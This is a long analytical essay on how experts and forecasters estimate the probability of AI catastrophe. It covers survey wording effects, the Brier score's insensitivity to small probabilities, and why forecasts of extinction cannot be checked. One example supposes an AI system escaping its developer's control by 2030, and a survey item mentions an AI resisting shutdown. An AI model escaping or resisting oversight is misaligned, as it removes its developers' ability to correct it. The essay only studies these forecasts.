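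Asking researchers about their worries gives a different impression again. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

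### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording comes from research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity. Karger and colleagues tested the effect on college graduates rather than the forecasters. Some of the graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, before giving their own estimates in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, their estimates of existential risk from AI differed from those of the other graduates by nearly six orders of magnitude.

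Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would reduce 5% to 1 in 20 million. Changing how the question was asked produced a gap of that size, and all the disagreements between named experts in this debate look small in comparison.

The new format changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Neither format is neutral. People with no figure in mind who have to enter a percentage will probably pick a whole number, and even 1% is high for a very unlikely event. In the new format, people start from tiny probabilities because they have just read about lightning, and they can make X as large as they like.

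Grace doubts that AI researchers are making the same mistake. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that if they believed the chance was 0.0001%, they would round it to 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which can't plausibly be attempts to express a minuscule chance. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect had been found only once. If thinking about other rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about AI's effects should have given lower ones, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

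These replies are stronger for high answers than for low ones. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, which makes the finding that three-quarters of researchers gave at least 1% less secure. Her argument from people who had thought more about the subject is also open to doubt, because someone who finds the danger plausible has more reason to keep thinking about it.

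The graduates' answers suggest that many of them had no real guess before reading the question and made one up from whatever it supplied. This is a deeper problem for Grace's first reply, which assumes that respondents already have a guess and then round it. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the conflicting medians in 2023 suggest that some of them also made up their guesses this way, on a much smaller scale.

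### Asking other people

The choice of people can matter as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The organisers adapted their question from the general one in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", asked people to choose a band instead of writing their own number as the researchers had, and ran their survey more than two years later. It isn't possible to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

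Relying on volunteers is also a problem for collections of expert opinion. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, so the average of their estimates should not be taken as the industry's opinion, though their reasons may be worth hearing.

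The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent, serious loss of human control over the future by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said too little was known to make an estimate. The AI Impacts surveys rarely record this last opinion, because nearly everyone who sees an extinction question there enters a number. Some of those people might have declined to give a number to a journalist.

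Even a match between two surveys can be poor evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked hundreds of language models the general AI Impacts question, word for word. The 10% in the title equals the median of the 2024 survey. But companies train these models on human writing that may well include articles about earlier surveys, so the models' answers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

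### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why one researcher puts the probability of doom at 1% and another at 25%. He asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He had written to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied.

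The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, while safety researchers averaged 1.29. These disagreements about how AI will work correspond roughly to the later steps of Carlsmith's argument.

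Agreement with a statement can be ambiguous too. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest. A journalist could quote only the first figure to show that experts are alarmed, or only the second to show that many are not.

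Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety. 63% of respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, or knew only the name. (In his abstract, Field says that only 21% had heard of it, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) He suggests starting with clearer teaching of such concepts.

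Teaching the concepts might help, but Field's survey does not show that learning them makes people more worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the whole group, which suggests that knowledge plays a smaller role. Field's safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than the other respondents with several ideas in ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could recommend teaching them those ideas instead.

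### What to make of one person's number

Suppose a researcher puts her p(doom) at 5%. The surveys show that many equally qualified people would give a number several times higher or lower. If she has no reason to think she understands the question better than they do, she should hold her 5% less firmly. She can't tell from the spread alone whether to raise or lower her estimate. Nor does the spread show that she has reasoned badly, because people with different evidence can reasonably reach different credences.

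She could give some weight to a group's opinion, but she would have to choose the group. Robins looked to superforecasters, whose estimates were low. If he had looked instead to the AI researchers in the 2024 survey, whose median was 10%, he would have had a reason to raise his 3%.

The average of many guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses if their errors cancel out. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, but warn that the effects of wording count against it. If the wording of a question pushes everyone's guess up, the average will be too high however many people answer.

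None of this is evidence that the true risk is small. The surveys can't establish that the chance of catastrophe is 10% or that it is 0.001%, since the low answers to the "1 in X" question came from the same unstable process as the high ones. Grace claims only that her surveys refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that this gives others a reason to investigate.

A person can also test her own sensitivity to wording. The researcher with 5% could write down her chance that people lose control of AI with disastrous results, then her chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind, and check that the second is at least as large as the first. She could restate 5% as 1 in 20, list it beside the chances of lightning strikes and plane crashes, and ask whether she still believes it. If her answer changes with each wording, she has not yet settled on a credence, and even a stable answer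 could be wrong.

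## Do numbers improve judgement compared with words?

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed to the wording.

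Two AI researchers with p(doom)s of 20% and 80% could likewise both call catastrophe a serious possibility and never find out that they disagreed.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. He had started with eleven phrases, but decided the evidence analysts worked with could not support such fine distinctions. No phrase in the final chart covers 15%. He wanted analysts to keep the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds they could not estimate.

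Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted. One accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". The poets also warned that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words, and Kent admitted they had a point. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

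Defining verbal probabilities doesn't reliably stop readers from misunderstanding them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, publishes a scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports, and found that many took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50%, even with the definitions in front of them. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. The verbal risk ratings that some AI companies use could be misread in the same way.

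### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Misunderstandings like these are a reason to define words clearly, but they don't show that numbers are more informative than well-defined words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock co-led. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics with percentages. One question, for example, was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

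The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression would cover, then compared the Brier scores before and after. Low, moderate and high confidence, for example, divide the scale into three, so every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. A phrase such as "we assess" implies only that something is more likely than not, which leaves two categories, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. The researchers also tried two seven-term scales, one with equal categories and one that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, which has narrower categories at the ends.

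The table gives the increase in the Brier score on the median question, with the mean increase in brackets. A larger increase means a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Median Brier score before rounding | Seven official terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | 0.9% (0.7%) | 1.2% (1.9%) | 7.3% (11.8%) | 22.1% (31.4%) |
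| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.6% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.5%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 9.9% (15.0%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 0.9% (0.8%) | 2.4% (3.3%) | 11.0% (17.8%) | 30.1% (48.6%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% (6.1%) | 10.2% (40.4%) | 54.7% (236.1%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |

Rounding made the forecasts worse in every case, though chance could explain two of the smallest differences. Rounding to phrases like "we assess" lost much of the information in even untrained people's forecasts. Rounding to seven official terms reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%, so the case for numbers over a good verbal scale is much weaker. But the calculation assumes that every reader interprets each term correctly, and the experiments with the IPCC's scale suggest that many would not, so the words would lose more information in practice.

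The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so low. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the score 625-fold, to 0.0625. A few easy questions like this can push up the mean percentage loss, so the medians are a better guide to the typical loss.

A small loss doesn't show that the exact numbers were worthless, either, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to fine distinctions, even real ones. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and her forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Her average Brier score is 1/6, or about 0.167. Rounding her forecasts to the middle of categories of width *w* adds *w*²/12 on average, which is 0.0017 for seven equal categories and 0.021 for two. Replacing her percentages with seven words would therefore worsen her score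 by only about 1%, and replacing them with two would worsen it by 12.5%.

### Who gained from precision, and when

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the fewest categories they could sort a person's forecasts into without making the forecasts detectably less accurate. The number was 11.3 for the average superforecaster and, in the simplest of their models, about 3.6 for an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster. These figures partly reflect how many questions each person answered, because a small loss of accuracy is easier to detect in a larger sample.

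Forecasters who had an hour's training or worked in teams could distinguish more categories of probability than the others. Education, skill with numbers and scores on reasoning tests made no clear difference. Forecasters who avoided multiples of ten gained no more from precision than those who used them, so the decimals in Robins's 17.42% are not evidence of finer judgement. Even eleven equal categories are each about nine percentage points wide.

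The benefit extended beyond easy, last-minute predictions. The researchers excluded near-certain forecasts made within two weeks of a question's closing date, then divided the rest into three equal groups by the time left to run. The results were broadly similar in each group, and a question's region or topic made little difference. But the average forecast had only 76 days to run. Separate evidence covers accuracy over decades.

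For p(doom), the most relevant forecasts are those below about 14%, where the medians of the AI Impacts surveys fall. (Forecasts above 86% count too, because a 95% chance that something will happen is a 5% chance that it won't.) With seven equal categories, rounding such forecasts to about 7% worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 32% at the median. For all forecasters together, it improved the median score by 0.5% but worsened the mean by 3.4%. Under a different scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both the median and the mean. This suggests that many ordinary forecasters gave extreme answers too readily.

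Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using numbers helped especially with very rare events. That fits the superforecasters' results, but people without a comparable record can't assume it applies to them.

### How numbers affect the people who read them

Officials have long worried that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving fictional scenarios to 208 officials at the US National War College. In one, the Islamic State group was holding three American aid workers. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%.

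The numbers did not make the officials more eager to act. On a seven-point scale, their support for the proposed missions was 0.1 points lower with numbers than with words, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 1,458 people recruited online, support was 0.45 points lower with numbers. A further 199 officials on a different course read only the hostage scenario, and their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. They were also more willing to wait for further information when given numbers.

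Perhaps the numbers made it easier to see that both steps had to go right. A 65% chance followed by an 80% chance gives 52%, which sounds less promising than "likely" and "very likely". But the researchers could not say whether readers had thought harder about the risks or disliked acting on numbers.

This is somewhat reassuring about p(doom), but both versions of the scenario told readers that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts had incomplete information. That warning may have stopped the numbers from looking more scientific than they were, and a headline about a 10% chance of extinction may not include such a warning. A cautious official in the scenario would also obviously hold off on the raid, but someone unwilling to act on a shaky estimate of AI risk might refuse to build a powerful system or refuse to restrict one.

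Readers also need to know how much evidence lies behind a number. We can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone who gives a 50% chance of doom may have no comparable grounds for it. US intelligence agencies have separate terms for likelihood and confidence but often seem to confuse them. In 2017 they reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", but none of them gave a probability. By contrast, people who state a p(doom) often don't say how confident they are in it.

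Speakers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues showed people factual claims, such as unemployment figures, with and without a statement of uncertainty. Adding a numerical range reduced people's trust in the figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that it might be higher or lower reduced it more. A researcher who says "5%, but anything from 1% to 20% seems defensible" might get a similar reception, though she would find it harder than a statistical agency to explain where her range comes from.

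### How numbers affect the people who choose them

The War College officials also had to estimate probabilities themselves for 35 questions, most of them about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned each official to answer either in percentages or by choosing from seven verbal terms. To compare the two groups fairly, they converted all the answers to the same seven levels before scoring them.

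The officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the other group, and the extra confidence made them less accurate. People recruited online showed a similar gap of 11%. The size of the gap depends on how the words are translated into numbers, and other reasonable methods give a gap of between 6% and 11% for the officials.

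Most of the harm was among the weakest performers. Without the worst-scoring quarter of officials, the gap fell to 5%, and among those who scored better than the median there was no reliable difference.

This result is compatible with the rounding study because the two measure different things. The rounding study measured what is lost when someone's fine distinctions are removed. The experiment with officials removed those distinctions from both groups and tested whether people chose roughly the right level. Someone can benefit from being able to say 60% rather than 70% and still say 95% too readily.

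The tournament forecasters had also volunteered to answer questions in their spare time, and they would learn the outcomes within months. A researcher who writes down her p(doom) for the first time is more like the officials, and she can't learn from the outcome.

### What training can do

Training can correct some of this. In the Good Judgment Project, organisers gave a randomly chosen group of forecasters an hour's instruction in topics such as base rates and common biases, and their Brier scores improved substantially and stayed better. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, finds that just two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

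Without training, the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports this for men and women, civilian and military staff, and US citizens and foreigners. Not every profession or task produces overconfidence, though. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked a large collection of Canadian intelligence forecasts, they found the analysts well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident.

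The officials could not have learned much about Russia's economy in two minutes. They more likely learned to use the scale differently, for instance by saying 85% where they would have said 95%. That is worth learning, and there is no obvious reason why people who forecast AI could not learn it too. Someone who is 99% sure of doom, or of survival, would benefit from noticing that people who feel that certain are often wrong.

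But people can't learn from this kind of training whether a p(doom) of 5% is too high or too low. Overconfident people give answers too close to 0% or 100%, which suggests raising the 5%. The officials in the 2025 study were also especially prone to believing untrue claims, which suggests lowering it. Neither finding came from questions about unprecedented catastrophes, so it would be a mistake to use either to correct the estimate.

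### How much of this applies to AI catastrophe

Stating a probability of doom as a number makes it clearer to others, even if the number is inaccurate. If someone says 20%, listeners know that she doesn't mean 80%, and they can ask for her reasons. They still need to know which outcome and deadline she means. A number would have helped John F. Kennedy in 1961. His military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

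It is harder to say whether numbers make judgements about AI more accurate. Forecasters in the forecasting tournament could practise and see how similar questions turned out, which nobody has been able to do with human extinction. This is a better reason for scepticism than the objection that AI catastrophe would be a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, and whether it has precedents depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Precise numbers were also useful in the tournament even though its organisers made no effort to choose questions that suited statistical methods.

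A good record on ordinary questions does little to fill this gap. Even if a superforecaster is reliable about elections and wars, a short calculation shows that her Brier score gives us very little reason to trust her when she says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and not 7%.

If an event has a true probability of *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the earlier formula for her expected Brier score simplifies to

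*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true probability is 2% and she says 7%, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025, which raises her expected score from 0.0196 to 0.0221. Her estimate is three and a half times the true risk, but the penalty is the same as for saying 57% when the true probability is 52%.

The penalty almost disappears for smaller risks. Someone who says 2% about events with a one-in-a-million chance overstates the risk by a factor of 20,000, but this adds only about 0.0004 to their average Brier score. An ordinary record of Brier scores would therefore barely show whether the college graduates who answered in percentages or those who answered "1 in X" were nearer the truth.

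| True probability | Stated probability | Overstated by a factor of | Cost in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 57% | 1.1 | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 7% | 3.5 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.0016 |
| 0.0001% | 2% | 20,000 | 0.0004 |

Averaging makes the error even harder to see. If one in ten of a forecaster's questions is about an event with a 2% chance, and she puts it at 7%, her overall score rises by only 0.00025. Her record will mostly reflect the questions with middling probabilities, and she could be excellent at those.

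The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, is better in some cases. It penalises saying 7% when the truth is 2% about five times as heavily as saying 57% when the truth is 52%. It also penalises false reassurance very heavily, such as saying one in a million when the truth is 2%. But the opposite mistake, saying 2% when the truth is one in a million, gets a light penalty, slightly smaller than the one for saying 7% when the truth is 2%. When Friedman and his co-authors used this score in the rounding study, they had to change every forecast of 0% to 1%, because a single wrong 0% would have received an infinite penalty, so that check could not test distinctions below 1%.

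It would be better to look separately at the events to which a forecaster gave about 7%, and count how many happened. With a hundred independent events, we should expect about seven if she is calibrated, and only two if the true chance is 2%. That difference is usually large enough to tell which is right. Twenty events often wouldn't be enough, because the chance that none of them happens is 67% if the true probability is 2%, and still 23% if it is 7%. Even if she passed the test on questions about coups and elections, that would show only that she can judge small risks of that sort.

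The difference between 2% and 7% can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 5%, so someone who believes 7% will buy it and someone who believes 2% won't. People who believe 52% and 57% would both buy it. The Brier score treats these two five-point errors alike because it gives equal weight to every threshold for action between 0% and 100%. For a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, many of the thresholds that matter are near 0%, where a good average score is least informative.

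## Can forecasts about the far future or unprecedented events be checked?

If a forecaster gives each of a hundred independent events a 7% chance, the outcomes are usually enough to show whether 2% would have been more accurate. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity during some period, and another gives 0.4%. We have no reason to prefer either estimate, so we start with a credence of 50% in each. Then the period passes safely. The first person had given this outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.6%, so our credence in the second estimate becomes

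0.996 / (0.9 + 0.996) ≈ 52.5%

Although the two estimates differ by a factor of 25, survival has lowered our credence in the higher one by only two and a half percentage points. Extinction would have raised it to about 96%, but nobody would have been alive to make that update.

More safe periods would raise our credence in the lower estimate, but slowly. If the risk were the same in every period, reaching 90% would take 22 safe periods in a row, or 220 years if each period lasts ten years. The danger from AI is also unlikely to stay constant for that long, so a safe 2020s would be weak evidence about the 2040s.

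The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty when the forecast is about extinction. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², where lower is better. The first term covers the case in which extinction happens. If nobody will be left to record that result, only (1 − *q*)*p*² remains, and that is lowest when *p* is 0. Someone who believes 10% would therefore do best by reporting 0%.

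Researchers sometimes ask about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, rather than extinction, because survivors could score the forecasts if it happened. But a period without such a catastrophe would still do little to show which of two low estimates was more accurate.

### Long-range forecasting records

People can eventually score forecasts about ordinary events decades away, and a few have tried. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that political experts generally did worse than simple statistical rules, such as extending recent trends. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Most p(doom) forecasts have much more distant deadlines.

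In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined forecasts made at least ten years in advance and concluded that we could learn little from them. Many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and it was hard to tell how difficult the questions had been. The review therefore leaves open whether people can forecast that far ahead.

The best evidence that forecasts about the far future can sometimes be checked is a 2023 analysis by Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen. It covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise had not helped in the short run.

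So some kinds of knowledge can stay useful for 25 years. But the researchers had chosen things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes quickly. Specialists could also learn from past cases, because several countries had built nuclear weapons before 1988. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls the study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasts, but expresses doubt about how far it applies.

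*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) points out that nobody can go through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving when each round takes decades. People who are good at forecasting the next few months may also have learned to assume that things will change more slowly than they expect, which could mislead them about the next few decades.

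Forecasters can avoid the wait by practising on past events whose outcomes they don't know, though Sempere considers this an imperfect shortcut. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it to forecast them. If researchers could do this, they would have a record of long-range forecasts without having to wait for the results. But every question would come from a history in which humanity survived, so the record could not show whether the system was good at predicting extinction.

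### What forecasters got wrong after 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament included near-term questions partly to find out whether accurate forecasters held different views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

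Both superforecasters and experts underestimated how much AI would progress. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to the results AI systems achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
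| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The last column gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the experts. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all of these tests. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between about 2 and 4. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

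The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters were also much too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction until extinction happened.

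Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing one group over the other. The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but still no more accurate than the rule that continued the trend.

The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so their track records give no reason to prefer a high p(doom) or a low one. This was a fairly weak test, though. With 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of each person's score, and many of the questions were about subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy, which someone who understands AI very well could know little about.

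Someone who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger by as much. Suppose a forecaster arrived at her p(doom) of 0.4% by giving transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by her deadline and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it did. If the test results persuaded her that transformative AI was certain to arrive by then, her p(doom) would rise to 2%. To reach 10%, she would also have to decide that transformative AI was more dangerous than she had thought, and a mathematics score is much weaker evidence of that.

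### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of p(doom), advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, although he argues in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no reference class.

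Many of the panel's forecasts have deadlines in 2030 or later, so its record is still short, but there are signs of the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel was far from unanimous. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on questions like this and what else those people believe, which would be a better test than one that also includes forecasts of hydrogen prices.

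Forecasters disagree about what the repeated misses mean. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see no special problem, because good forecasters are sometimes wrong and AI abilities tend to improve together, so several misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. They think forecasters might do better to reason from a general theory, such as that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power, though Tetlock's earlier work had made people suspicious of forecasters who rely on one big idea.

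The panel's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, shows how much this matters for estimates of catastrophe. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The overall estimates in the table come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

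| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader who thinks the panel is underestimating AI progress again could give more weight to the bottom row, raising her estimate for 2050 from 2% towards 5%. She would still be relying on the experts' judgement about how dangerous rapid progress would be, and that judgement has not been checked against any test score.

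### Early signs

Even if nobody can score a forecast of extinction, people can score forecasts of nearer events that bear on it. Their choice of events will depend on how they expect a disaster to happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which about half the questions concerned tests related to AI research. That focus suits people who expect AI to cause a disaster by speeding up its own development, but it is less useful to anyone who expects a different cause.

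An early sign also needs to be something the two sides disagree about. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, although superforecasters have generally given lower estimates of extinction than experts. The likelihood ratio will be about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if the event happens and about 1.3 in the experts' favour if it doesn't, so neither result could settle an argument about extinction.

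The 2022 tournament included a sharper, if odd, question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1, which is about as weak as the evidence from one safe period in the extinction example.

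A question's exact wording can make it a poor test of what forecasters foresaw. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, so a panellist who had correctly foreseen that the government was ready to step in would have received no credit.

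### Conditional questions

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the risk from AI. They ended up with 75 such questions, which link an event we can observe to one we can't.

Suppose a woman with a p(doom) of 5% gives a 20% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030. She says an escape would raise her p(doom) to 13%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 3% if there is no escape:

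0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%

She has committed herself in advance, so her friends can see whether she keeps her word. But what happens in 2030 can test only her 20%, not whether 13% was the right response to an escape. Someone else might lower his estimate after an escape because he expects it to frighten governments into acting. Some of the institute's panellists reasoned this way in 2026, when they predicted that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

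Forecasters can also ask conditional questions about policy, but Astral Codex Ten explains two difficulties with them. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the answer. And even an accurate answer may not show cause and effect. For example, if governments restrict AI once it has become dangerous, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions did no harm.

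Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study the second difficulty. They can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on, then observe the effect directly and compare it with an AI system's prediction. This could show whether forecasters understand cause and effect in the game, but the researchers would still need a reason to think the skill carries over to AI policy.

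### Forecasting what other people will say

In 2021, Ezra Karger and his colleagues proposed a different solution, called reciprocal scoring. Two groups answer the same question separately, and the organisers score each forecaster on how well she predicts the other group's median answer. They can score the forecasts the same day, even if the question is about 2100. They hope that forecasters who can't consult the other group will predict its median best by looking for the true answer, since the other group is looking for it too.

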